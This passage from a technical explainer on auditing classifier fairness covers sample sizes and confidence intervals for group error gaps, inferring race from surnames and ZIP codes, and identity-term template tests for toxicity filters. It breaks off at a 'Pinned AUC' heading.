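A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. Intervals built this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. If both false negative rates are near 20%, the standard error is √(0.16/294 + 0.16/532), or 0.029, so the margin is ±5.7 percentage points.

If the filter misses 22% of the toxic comments about heterosexual people and 18% of those about transgender people, the measured gap is 4 points and the interval runs from −1.7 to 9.7. The evaluator can't tell which group's abuse the filter misses more often, or conclude that the filter is unbiased. False positive rates can be compared more precisely because most comments are harmless. With about 997 harmless comments about heterosexual people and 1,967 about transgender people, error rates near 20% would give a margin of error of 3.0 points for the gap.

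The smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. Even with unlimited toxic comments about transgender people, having only 294 about heterosexual people would keep the margin of error at 4.6 points. For similar reasons, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), a theoretical analysis, measures the size of an audit by the minimum number of samples it needs from each group.

Precision also requires many examples, because halving the margin takes four times as many. A margin of 2 points would take about 3,070 toxic comments per group. To find that many about heterosexual people, raters would need about 13,500 comments that mention them, more than ten times the published number. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) counts 1,432 comments about heterosexual people and 2,759 about transgender people in the larger release of the dataset, which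 lowers the margin only to 5.4 points. A developer who trains a classifier on nine tenths of the original comments and tests it on the rest has a margin of 18 points.

These margins account only for random sampling error, not for raters' mistakes or the way Jigsaw preselected comments for identity labelling. The samples also aren't fully independent, because a comment that mentions both groups counts in both.

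### How large a gap has to be

If the true gap were 5.7 points, the interval in this comparison would exclude zero only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To have an 80% chance of being detected (80% "power"), a true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 8.1 points.

*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, does this calculation for each attribute, using the number of positive cases in the smallest group. When it simulated a true gap of 5 points, groups of 1,000 patients gave 15% power and groups of 8,000 gave 73%. No subgroup in its benchmark had 8,000 patients.

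*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) sets a stricter target, a 95% chance of measuring a 5-point gap in true positive rates to within 1 point. The paper simulates a classifier with true positive rates of 95% and 90% in two groups. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group is positive. Meeting the target took at least 96,000 labelled examples. The formula above gives about 98,000 if the smaller group has the lower rate. Only 4% of those examples are positive cases from the smaller group, and they contribute most of the uncertainty.

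Some evaluators set a minimum group size, but the minimum is usually low. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. One comparison, of hospital readmissions by race, uses 43 positive cases in one group and 31 in another. If the classifier missed about 20% of the positive cases in each group, the margin of error on the difference between their miss rates would be 18 points, or somewhat more because some patients appear more than once.

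The same audit found that such results can change when models are rerun under different numerical settings. It checked whether each fairness gap still passed or failed a limit of 5 points. Of the 17 verdicts where the gap's confidence interval contained the limit, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models, sets its rules in advance. Its software labels any slice with fewer than 25 pairs of test cases "insufficient sample" and prints an interval but no test result. This at least prevents readers from mistaking a lack of data for evidence that the model is unbiased.

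### Intersections

A classifier can treat women and Black people acceptably on average and still fail Black women, so evaluators also want to examine combinations of attributes. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups.

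A test set of 100,000 people, spread evenly across the 2,592 groups, would have about 39 in each. If a fifth were positive cases, each group would have about eight, and the margin of error for comparing two groups' false negative rates would be about 39 percentage points. Real populations are far less even, so many groups would be empty. Testing every group also produces false alarms, because at the usual 5% significance level a fair classifier would appear to treat about 130 groups differently.

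The formula for the standard error is also unreliable in very small groups. If a classifier makes no mistakes on eight examples, the estimated variance is zero, even though eight examples are too few to show that the classifier never errs. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) therefore switches to a Bayesian estimate when a group has fewer than 30 favourable or 30 unfavourable decisions. The paper also finds that some groups are too small for a test of demographic parity to detect any disadvantage. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, for example, the test cannot detect that a group with fewer than 35 members fares worse than others, even if every member is rejected.

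They also compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points. On COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, they randomly split the data into training and test sets 20 times. The fixed limit flagged one small group in roughly half the splits, while their test gave the same result for that group every time. On Adult, a census dataset, the fixed limit missed a statistically significant gap in a large group because the gap was below 10 points.

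Raters for Civil Comments mark race and gender separately, so a comment labeled both "black" and "transgender" may be about a Black transgender person or about two different people. Even a large number of such comments would not isolate a classifier's bias on comments about Black transgender people.

A fairness definition by Kearns and colleagues relaxes the standard for small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that, if the limit on this product is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, even if the classifier is always wrong about its members and always right about everyone else.

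Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting a minimum performance for every group and deciding who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a classifier is right about 20 of 25 people in a group, an accuracy of 80%. Their "optimist" presumes the classifier is fair and accepts any accuracy the data can't rule out, up to 93%. Their "pessimist" accepts only the accuracy the data establish, 67%. More data would bring the two figures closer together. They acknowledge that the optimist's rule may reward an organisation for not collecting more data, although in their experiments the score under this rule tended to rise as they added data.

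*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score with a similar weakness. The score counts only the part of each group's gap that exceeds the margin of error, then averages over groups. With a margin of 5.7 points, a gap of 8 points counts as 2.3 and a gap of 4 points counts as zero. This keeps noise out of the score, but an organisation could lower its score by testing fewer people, which widens the margin. A zero should therefore count as "not established" rather than "fair".

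Another approach uses data from related groups. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) models a group's error rate as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute such as sex or age, and a remainder specific to the combination. Its estimate for older women draws on data about other women and other older people, and relies on that data more when there are fewer older women. The method was at least competitive with earlier ones on the datasets tested, and better in some settings with intersecting attributes. However, a problem unique to a small intersection looks like noise, so the method will partly smooth it away.

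### How many examples to annotate

If group labels are missing, an evaluator can pay people to annotate a sample, but needs to know how large it should be. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) proposes a confidence interval for this purpose, using a method called Bernstein-bounded unfairness after Bernstein's inequality in probability theory.

The evaluator chooses a cost for each kind of prediction, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The bias δ is the average cost in the protected group minus the average cost in the other group. To estimate it, divide the cost of each annotated example by its group's share of the data, give it a plus sign for the protected group and a minus sign for the other, and average the results. The chance that this estimate, δ̄, is more than t away from the true bias satisfies

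Pr(|δ̄ − δ| > t) ≤ 2 exp( −nt² / (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)) )

Here n is the number of examples, C is the highest possible cost, γ is a lower bound on the smaller group's share, and σ² is the variance of the individual contributions. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin of a 95% interval. The evaluator can use the same bound for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds by changing the cost and the choice of examples to annotate.

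For the 826 toxic comments about heterosexual and transgender people, again with false negative rates near 20%, the bound gives a margin of about 9.3 points, compared with 5.7 for the ordinary interval. The bound holds for samples of any size, while the ordinary interval is an approximation that needs fairly large samples. But to use the bound, the evaluator must know the variance or assume a safe value for it.

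Ethayarajh tested the intervals on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its ten genres, such as fiction and travel, stood in for demographic groups, and the intervals estimated gaps in the share of annotators who disagreed with the accepted answer. The true gaps were known and ranged from −2.4 to 2.9 points. Even with samples of only 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true gap every time. This confirms that the intervals are safe but also suggests they are wider than necessary.

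WinoBias is a set of 3,160 sentences that tests for gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. In the best-known result, Ethayarajh calculated that if a system is 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, establishing bias with 95% confidence would take at least 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as WinoBias has. With WinoBias, the measured gap would have to be at least 9.75 points for the same confidence.

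These figures depend on Ethayarajh's very pessimistic assumption that the variance σ² is 4, its highest possible value, with C set to 1 and γ to 0.5. With two equal groups, each sentence contributes 2, −2 or 0, and the variance can reach 4 only if the system gets every sentence wrong. For a system that errs on 20% of sentences, the variance is about 0.8, so the same bound requires only about 2,450 sentences and the ordinary interval about 980. WinoBias is therefore large enough to establish a measured gap of 5 points in such a system, if its sentences count as independent examples. A gap of 1 point would take nearly 25,000 sentences even with the ordinary interval, so the general warning still holds for small gaps.

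### Adding examples without task labels

When group labels are scarce, Ethayarajh's method shows how much a given amount of annotation can establish. Ji and colleagues instead assume that the evaluator knows everyone's group but has the correct answer for only a few examples, as when a bank knows its applicants' ages but not yet which of them will repay.

The classifier still gives every unlabelled example a score. If the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of examples with a score of 0.9 are positive, and likewise for other scores, they can substitute for the missing labels. For example, if three comments have calibrated scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected number of toxic comments is 1.8. If a filter flags only the first two, the expected number missed is 0.3, so the estimated false negative rate is 0.3/1.8, or 17%.

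Real classifiers are often badly calibrated, and differently for different groups. Ji and colleagues use the labelled examples to fit a correction for each group:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s)))

where s is the original score. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the score stays as it is. The groups' values of a, b and c come from a shared distribution, so a group with few labels borrows from the others. The method then applies many plausible corrections to the unlabelled examples and reports the resulting range of gaps.

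Ji and colleagues treated the gap in the full test set as the truth and measured how far the estimates were from it on average. These results are for Adult, with errors in percentage points:

| Gap measured | Classifier | Labelled examples | Error, labelled only | Error, unlabelled added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by race | Neural network | 10 | 18.5 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy, by race | Neural network | 100 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
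| Accuracy, by race | Neural network | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| True positive rate, by gender | Neural network | 200 | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| Accuracy, by gender | Random forest | 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The gains are largest when there are few labels. In the last row, the unlabelled examples made the estimate worse, because a correction of the wrong shape introduces an error that more unlabelled data can't remove. Ji and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated accuracy gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. They also found that the intervals tended to become overconfident as the number of labels grew.

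An evaluator can't learn much from ten labels about how a classifier's scores go wrong in each group. With so few, the method relies mainly on its starting assumption that the scores are roughly right, which is risky when they may be biased. If a filter scores harmless comments about gay people too high, and few of those comments have labels, the method will count many of them as toxic and underestimate the false positive rate. The evaluator still needs enough labels from every group to detect that kind of error.

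Later methods use more information to fill in the missing answers. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) uses the classifier's score and other known features to predict them separately within each group. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tested its method on predictions of critical outcomes for hospital patients. Compared with using labelled data alone, the method reduced the error in estimates of subgroup performance by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

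None of this would help much with Civil Comments, where most comments have toxicity labels but lack identity labels. A comment whose group is unknown can't be assigned to either side of a comparison, so an evaluator has to pay for more annotation or infer the groups.

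## Inferring identity from names, words and small samples

To infer identity, the evaluator starts with information already available for everyone, such as a surname, an address or the text of a comment. An outside source, such as a census or a small annotated sample, shows how that information relates to group membership, and the evaluator uses this relation to guess the group of everyone else. Many of these guesses are wrong, and how much they distort the measured gap between groups depends on which guesses are wrong as well as how many.

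### Surnames and addresses

The standard American method for inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it to study racial disparities in care, and regulators later adopted it for lending, where companies generally may not ask about race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) traces its best-known uses to a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank. The case ended in a $98 million fine, and critics disputed whether guesses about race could support it.

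BISG needs two census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each common surname, Pr(r | s). The other gives the share of each racial group's national population that lives in each area, Pr(g | r). Bayes' theorem combines them:

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) Pr(g | r) / Σ Pr(r′ | s) Pr(g | r′)

where the sum runs over all racial groups r′. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two groups, that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. Suppose also that a particular ZIP code is home to 6 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The two products are 0.30 × 0.0006 = 0.00018 and 0.70 × 0.0001 = 0.00007. The probability that someone with this surname and ZIP code is Black is therefore 0.00018/0.00025, or 72%. The surname alone gave 30%.

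Multiplying the two terms is valid only if surname and location are independent within each racial group. Asian Americans named Kim, for example, may be more likely to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown than Asian Americans with other surnames, which would violate the assumption (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*).

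The census often undercounts minorities, and its surname tables omit many of their rarer surnames, so BISG's errors correlate strongly with race, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). The newest tables, released in April 2026, cover 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, common first names. For the roughly 10% of voters whose surnames are not in the surname table, *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) estimates probabilities from linguistically similar names. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the surname table with lists of names associated with each group. This method matched standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and the paper also uses it to predict religious sect in Lebanon.

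North Carolina's voter file records self-reported race, so researchers can check inferred race against it. Xin and colleagues used a version of BISG that includes first names and assigned 1.85 million voters to their most probable group. They describe the accuracy as relatively high for Black voters because 74% of those it labelled Black were Black. But of the 433,825 voters who reported being Black, it labelled only 65% as Black and labelled 32% as white.

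### Identity terms in text

For text, the outside source can be a dictionary. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) presents TIDAL, a lexicon of 15,123 English identity terms in three categories: religion; race, nationality and ethnicity; and sexual orientation and gender. Klu and Sethi started from public sources, such as United Nations population tables and glossaries by LGBTQ organisations, and language experts added plurals, misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks". The lexicon lists each term's possible senses: which group it refers to, whether it is neutral or pejorative, and whether it also has a meaning unrelated to identity.

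The accompanying tool, TIDE, splits a comment into words, tags their grammatical roles and looks them up in the lexicon. An optional step then checks whether an ambiguous word such as "black" describes a person.

Klu and Sethi compared several versions of the tool with the human identity annotations in Civil Comments. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's labels that are right with the share of the human labels that it finds. Simple lookup scored 91.1% and a trained model 91.9%. Checking that a matched term referred to a person lowered the score, because it discarded too many genuine mentions. These results partly provide the comparison between raters and word matching that Borkan and colleagues left to future work. However, the scoring counted only annotations that match a term in the lexicon. Klu and Sethi acknowledge that TIDAL lacks phrases such as "same-sex marriage",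 which were a main reason for using raters.

They also tested the tool as an aid to annotators, on 337 comments with at least five annotators each:

| Help given | Agreement (1 is perfect) | Seconds per judgement | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 82.5 | 2,623 |
| Suggestions from lookup | 0.76 | 45.5 | 1,981 |
| Suggestions after checking for people | 0.63 | 64 | 1,905 |

The savings are large, but the rise in agreement is harder to interpret because annotators who accept the same suggestion agree even when it is wrong. They may also stop looking for mentions that the tool missed. In a separate test on 298 comments, showing raters which identity group a comment mentioned raised their agreement about toxicity by 10%, and adding whether the term was pejorative raised it by 14%. Showing raters this information risks letting the lexicon influence the toxicity labels treated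 as correct, as well as the group labels.

### From guesses to group rates

Once everyone has a probability of belonging to each group, the evaluator has to turn these probabilities into a rate for each group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) analyses two ways of doing this. As in the earlier lending example, A is a person's true group and D is the decision. Z is the proxy information.

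The threshold estimator assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. It drops anyone who reaches the threshold for no group, and averages D over the people assigned to each group. The weighted estimator keeps everyone and counts each person fractionally:

rate for group u = Σ Pr(Aᵢ = u | Zᵢ) Dᵢ / Σ Pr(Aᵢ = u | Zᵢ)

Someone with a 72% probability of being Black counts as 0.72 of a Black applicant and 0.28 of a white one.

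Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two neighbourhoods of 100 loan applicants each. The high-income neighbourhood has 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and the low-income neighbourhood has 30 of group a and 70 of group b. The evaluator knows only which neighbourhood each applicant lives in. The first two policies below are theirs, and the third is another invented case. Each gap is the figure for group a minus the figure for group b, in percentage points, and the threshold is 0.5.

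| Lending policy | True gap | Threshold | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approve 70% of a and 80% of b in the high-income neighbourhood, 20% of a and 30% of b in the other | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Approve 70% of a and 50% of b in both neighbourhoods | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

Under the first policy, the threshold estimator counts all 100 residents of the high-income neighbourhood as members of group a, including 30 successful applicants from group b. In the other neighbourhood it counts members of a as members of b, so it reports the largest possible gap. The weighted estimator measures the gap exactly under this policy but detects very little of it under the third.

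The reason follows from a short derivation. Let M be 1 if a person belongs to group u and 0 otherwise, so that Pr(A = u | Z) is the same as E(M | Z). As the sample grows, the weighted estimate approaches

E[ E(M | Z) E(D | Z) ] / Pr(A = u)

The true rate is the average decision among members, which can be written as

E[ E(MD | Z) ] / Pr(A = u)

Subtract the second from the first. Because E(MD | Z) − E(M | Z) E(D | Z) is the covariance of M and D among people with the same Z,

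bias = −E[ Cov(M, D | Z) ] / Pr(A = u)

Under the third policy, the covariance for group a in each neighbourhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.042. Group a makes up half of the applicants, so the bias is −0.084, and the estimated approval rate is 61.6% instead of 70%. For group b the bias is +0.084, which gives 58.4% instead of 50%.

The estimation bias disappears if group membership is unrelated to the decision among people with the same proxy information. This holds when the proxy information includes all the classifier's inputs, because people with the same inputs get the same decision. But the probabilities of group membership must then be correct given all those inputs, and a table of surnames and ZIP codes can't provide such probabilities. To compare error rates instead of approval rates, the evaluator restricts the data to people with the same true outcome, such as those who would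 repay, and the probabilities must be correct within that subset.

The estimator hides a gap when members of a group fare worse than other people with the same surnames and addresses. This is a serious weakness because many audits are meant to detect unequal treatment of otherwise similar people. If members of the disadvantaged group fare better than others with the same surnames and addresses, as under the second policy, the estimator exaggerates the gap.

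Both errors appear in real data. Chen and colleagues used about 17 million American mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race, and inferred race from the census tract alone. The threshold estimator exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. The weighted estimator understated them, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 excluded 63% of applicants instead of 6.5% and exaggerated the gaps further. Without the true labels, an evaluator would not know which threshold to choose.

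Xin and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when they assigned each North Carolina voter the average car insurance premium for drivers of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when using self-reported race and $3.42 higher when using inferred race. Misclassifying voters' race would have reduced the gap to $1.71 if the errors had been unrelated to premiums. The gap grew instead because inferred race and premiums both depend on ZIP code.

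The BIRDiE method in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) makes a different assumption from the weighted estimator. Race may affect the outcome directly, but surname must be unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other observed information are known. The assumption suits a lender that treats Black applicants worse whatever their names, but it would fail for a hiring tool that reacts to the names themselves.

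### Choosing the attribute classifier

An attribute classifier is any model that predicts group membership from other features. Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* that choosing the most accurate one can give a worse estimate of bias. They trained seven models to predict gender on the Adult census data and used each to estimate a gender gap in true positive rates. The actual gap was 11.5 points. A support vector machine with 83.8% accuracy gave an estimate of 20.5 points. A logistic regression that used only marital status, occupation and family relationship was the least accurate of the seven, at 82.7%, but its estimate of 12.0 points was the closest.

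To explain this, they assume that the attribute classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the decision among people with the same true group and correct answer. The measured gap is then the true gap times a factor γ. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of each group that the attribute classifier gets wrong among positive cases. If the groups are equally large there and the two shares add up to less than 1, the factor simplifies to

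γ = (1 − e₁ − e₂) / (1 − (e₁ − e₂)²)

With 10% errors in each group, γ is 0.80, so a 10-point gap looks like 8 points. With 20% errors in one group and none in the other, the overall accuracy is the same, but γ rises to 0.83. Uneven errors can therefore improve the measurement, even though they look unfair. But the assumption excludes cases like the North Carolina premiums, where the errors were related to the outcome and the gap grew.

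Awasthi and colleagues also prove that when an evaluator has group labels for some people and correct answers for others, but never both for the same person, the data can be consistent with both a classifier that has no gap and one that has the largest possible gap. They therefore recommend collecting group labels for a few people whose correct answers are known, and propose an algorithm for choosing whom to label.

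### Estimating shares instead of individuals

An evaluator who wants only group rates doesn't need to know each person's group. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) uses quantification, a branch of machine learning that estimates how common a category is in a sample without trying to label each member correctly.

Suppose a bank approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, and a quantifier estimates that women make up 20% of the approved applicants and 35% of the rejected ones. That makes 80 approved women and 210 rejected women. The estimated approval rate is therefore 80 out of 290, or 28%, for women and 320 out of 710, or 45%, for men.

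Such shares can be estimated by correcting for a classifier's known errors. If an attribute classifier labels 80% of women and 10% of men as female, and it labels 24% of the approved applicants as female, then the true share p satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24, so p is 20%. This estimates the total correctly even though many individual labels are wrong. Both rates have to come from a sample with known gender, and they should be measured separately for approved and rejected applicants in case they differ.

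Fabris and colleagues show that the threshold and weighted estimators are special cases of quantification. Other quantification methods estimated demographic parity more accurately than either in tests of five common difficulties, including populations that change after the labelled sample is collected. Two methods estimated the gap precisely but classified individuals poorly, which makes them less useful to anyone who wants to infer a particular person's group.

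### Bounds from a small labelled subset

If group labels exist for a small part of the data, the evaluator can also use them to find out in which direction the weighted estimator errs. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, pair it with a second estimate, the slope of a linear regression of the decision on the probability of membership. Let b be that probability, M actual membership, and Δ the true gap between members and non-members. In large samples,

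weighted gap = Δ − E[ Cov(D, M | b) ] / Var(M)

regression slope = Δ + E[ Cov(D, b | M) ] / Var(b)

The first line is the earlier bias formula applied to the difference between two groups. If both average covariances have the same sign, the true gap lies between the weighted gap and the slope, and the sign determines which of the two is larger. Checking the signs requires the labelled subset.

Under the third lending policy above, the slope is (64% − 56%)/(0.7 − 0.3), or 20 points, so the bounds are 3.2 and 20 points, and the true gap equals the upper bound. Under the second policy, the signs differ, and both estimates, 18.4 and 115 points, exceed the true gap of 10. An evaluator who didn't check the signs would report false bounds.

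Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on predictions of voter turnout in six southern states, with 150,000 voters per state and self-reported race for only 1,500 of them. Allowing for sampling error, the bounds contained the true gap every time. On average, they were 3.8 times narrower than those of an earlier method by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, which needs no labelled subset but gave bounds from about −50 to 50 points.

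That still implies an average width of roughly 26 points. If a quarter of the 1,500 labelled voters were Black, an ordinary confidence interval for the gap in predicted turnout, calculated from the labelled voters alone, would be at most about 12 points wide. The simpler calculation may therefore be better when the labelled subset is a random sample of this size. The bounds look more useful when the labelled people are unrepresentative, as volunteers often are, but the evaluator then has to assume that the covariances have the same signs for everyone else.

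### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn uses inferred race to test its own ranking systems. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes the system, Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE). It draws on BISG, which matches surnames and ZIP codes to 2010 census tables, and on a voluntary survey in which about 6% of American members reported their race or ethnicity. LinkedIn had tried using the survey alone, corrected for self-selection, but the estimates got the size of the bias wrong, even though they got its direction right.

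Before each measurement, the company's responsible AI team adds noise to the survey answers. Each answer has a 5.26% chance of changing to a different category, so nobody can be certain what a member reported. The team also lowers probabilities above 0.825 by a small random amount, which makes survey answers harder to tell apart from BISG estimates.

The responsible AI team holds the race probabilities, and the product team holds the ranking system's scores and outcomes. Both teams encrypt the member IDs with their own keys, and the order of encryption doesn't affect the result, so records of the same member match even though neither team can read the shared IDs. The product team also encrypts its outcomes in a way that allows the encrypted values to be added together and multiplied by known numbers. The responsible AI team multiplies them by the race probabilities and adds up the results,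 and the product team decrypts only the totals. LinkedIn then deletes the data on individual members. Members can opt out, as Badrinarayanan and colleagues explained in their account of an earlier version.

Osoba and colleagues report two measurements. In the first, on a system that ranks members, they combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else. They checked whether the lower-ranked of two adjacent members turned out to be more relevant, and found no significant sign that either group was ranked too high or too low in the top six positions. In the second, they compared the quality of recommendations that members of six racial and ethnic groups received. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped, but every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. This is probably because LinkedIn had to exclude members outside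 the United States and in some states, so the people tested were not typical of the system's users.

These results are weak evidence that the systems are fair. PPRE relies on the weighted estimator, so it can miss unequal treatment of people with similar names and addresses. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members whose surname and ZIP code reveal little count almost equally towards every group, which pulls measured gaps towards zero. Their confidence intervals also leave out BISG's errors. They report a disparity only if the groups' intervals don't overlap. For two independent estimates with equally wide 95% intervals, the gap must therefore be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test.

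### Whether to infer race at all

Some objections apply even if the inference is accurate. Fabris and colleagues note that assigning people an identity from outside can itself harm them, and that proxies can reinforce stereotypes. Awasthi and colleagues warn that a model built for internal audits may later be used for other purposes.

As with collecting demographic data, the argument for inferring identity is that bias may otherwise stay hidden. Awasthi and colleagues argue that even preliminary evidence can help win resources for a more careful evaluation. Inference can also be done in ways that avoid some of the harm. LinkedIn rejected a plan to infer race from members' stated affiliations because it would have assigned a race to individuals. PPRE computes probabilities for one measurement and never stores them, and quantification can work even with models that are poor at identifying individuals.

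These designs largely address the fear of a permanent list of people by race, as long as the company follows its own rules, but not the objection to the categories. BISG can estimate only the groups in the census tables, and the six that LinkedIn uses include no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent. The American government added one in 2024, but federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Osoba and colleagues point out that European countries differ over which ethnic distinctions matter and how to record them, so there is no comparable table to start from.

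## Template sentences that change only the identity term

An evaluator can write test comments and so know which group each one mentions. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes how Jigsaw did this before it had the Civil Comments annotations. An early toxicity classifier, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, gave unreasonably high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues wanted to know how far the problem extended, but they had no demographic data on the people who wrote or read the comments. They therefore asked the narrower question of whether the classifier performed better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others.

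### The templates

Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless and toxic templates and inserted the same identity terms into both. Here are four of them:

| Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|
| I am a [term] person, ask me anything | I hate all [term] |
| [term] people are just like everyone else | [term] people are gross and universally terrible |

In one toxic template, the speaker states an identity and then insults the reader, so the insult isn't aimed at the identity. The templates combine 50 identity terms, including "queer", "Sikh", "elderly" and "Canadian", with names and adjectives to produce 77,000 sentences. Half of the sentences for each term are toxic.

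Because of this balance, the identity term does not help predict the correct answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* that on such a test set, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity. The two criteria conflicted in the lending example because more people in one group would repay.

### Equality difference

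To summarise the error rates of 50 terms in one number, Dixon and colleagues add up how far each term's rate is from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, FPRₜ is the rate on sentences with term t, and the sum runs over all terms. Here is an invented example with three terms:

| Term | Harmless sentences | Wrongly flagged | FPRₜ | Distance from overall rate |
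|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Muslim | 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Christian | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | Sum: 0.40 |

"Christian" adds more to the total than "Muslim", even though the filter makes the fewest mistakes on harmless sentences about Christians. The total measures how much the error rates vary between terms, so an evaluator has to look at the separate rates to see which terms the filter treats badly. The false negative equality difference works the same way with missed toxic sentences.

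If the filter wrongly flagged 90 sentences for every term, the equality difference would be zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every sentence the same answer gets a perfect score, even though it is useless. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) used 576 pairs of template sentences with male and female terms. With two groups of equal size, the overall rate lies halfway between the two group rates, so the equality difference is the gap between them. For classifiers trained on a collection of sexist tweets, the gap in false positive rates ranged from 13.6 to 36.5 points, and the bias was always against female terms. Likewise, the classifier with the smallest gap was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.536 on the templates.

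The total also grows with the number of terms, so a result for 50 terms can't be compared with one for two.

### The mitigation experiment

Dixon and colleagues used the templates to test Jigsaw's remedy of adding harmless Wikipedia passages about frequently attacked identities. They trained three versions of the same type of neural network. The baseline used only the original comments, the mitigated version added the 4,620 chosen passages, and the control added the same number of random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times because results vary between training runs. They set each classifier's threshold where its false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal.

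| Version | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | Average AUC on templates | Average AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Random control | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| Mitigated | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The false positive totals probably add up all ten runs. They exceed 50, the maximum for 50 terms in a single run, since no term's rate can differ from the overall rate by more than 1. A notebook from the same team (Conversation AI, 2018) also groups each model's training runs together when it computes an equality difference. If the totals do cover ten runs, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points in the baseline and 11 in the mitigated version.

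The control matters because adding passages gives the classifier more text, a larger share of it harmless and some of it in encyclopedic prose, and any of these changes might have reduced the bias. The random passages, which were about as long as the chosen ones according to Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, make the same changes without specifically supplying harmless uses of the identity terms. The control's total was slightly higher than the baseline's, so the 29% drop in the mitigated version came from the choice of passages. However, the test used terms that the remedy had targeted, and it doesn't show whether the gain carries over to real comments.

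Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased classifier from an unfair use of it. If a filter scores every comment containing the word "gay" too highly and a site deletes high-scoring comments, the site silences people who write about being gay. If moderators review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones immediately, those people's comments appear sooner than everyone else's. If the site publishes all approved comments at the same time, the bias may have no effect on writers.

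### Pinned AUC

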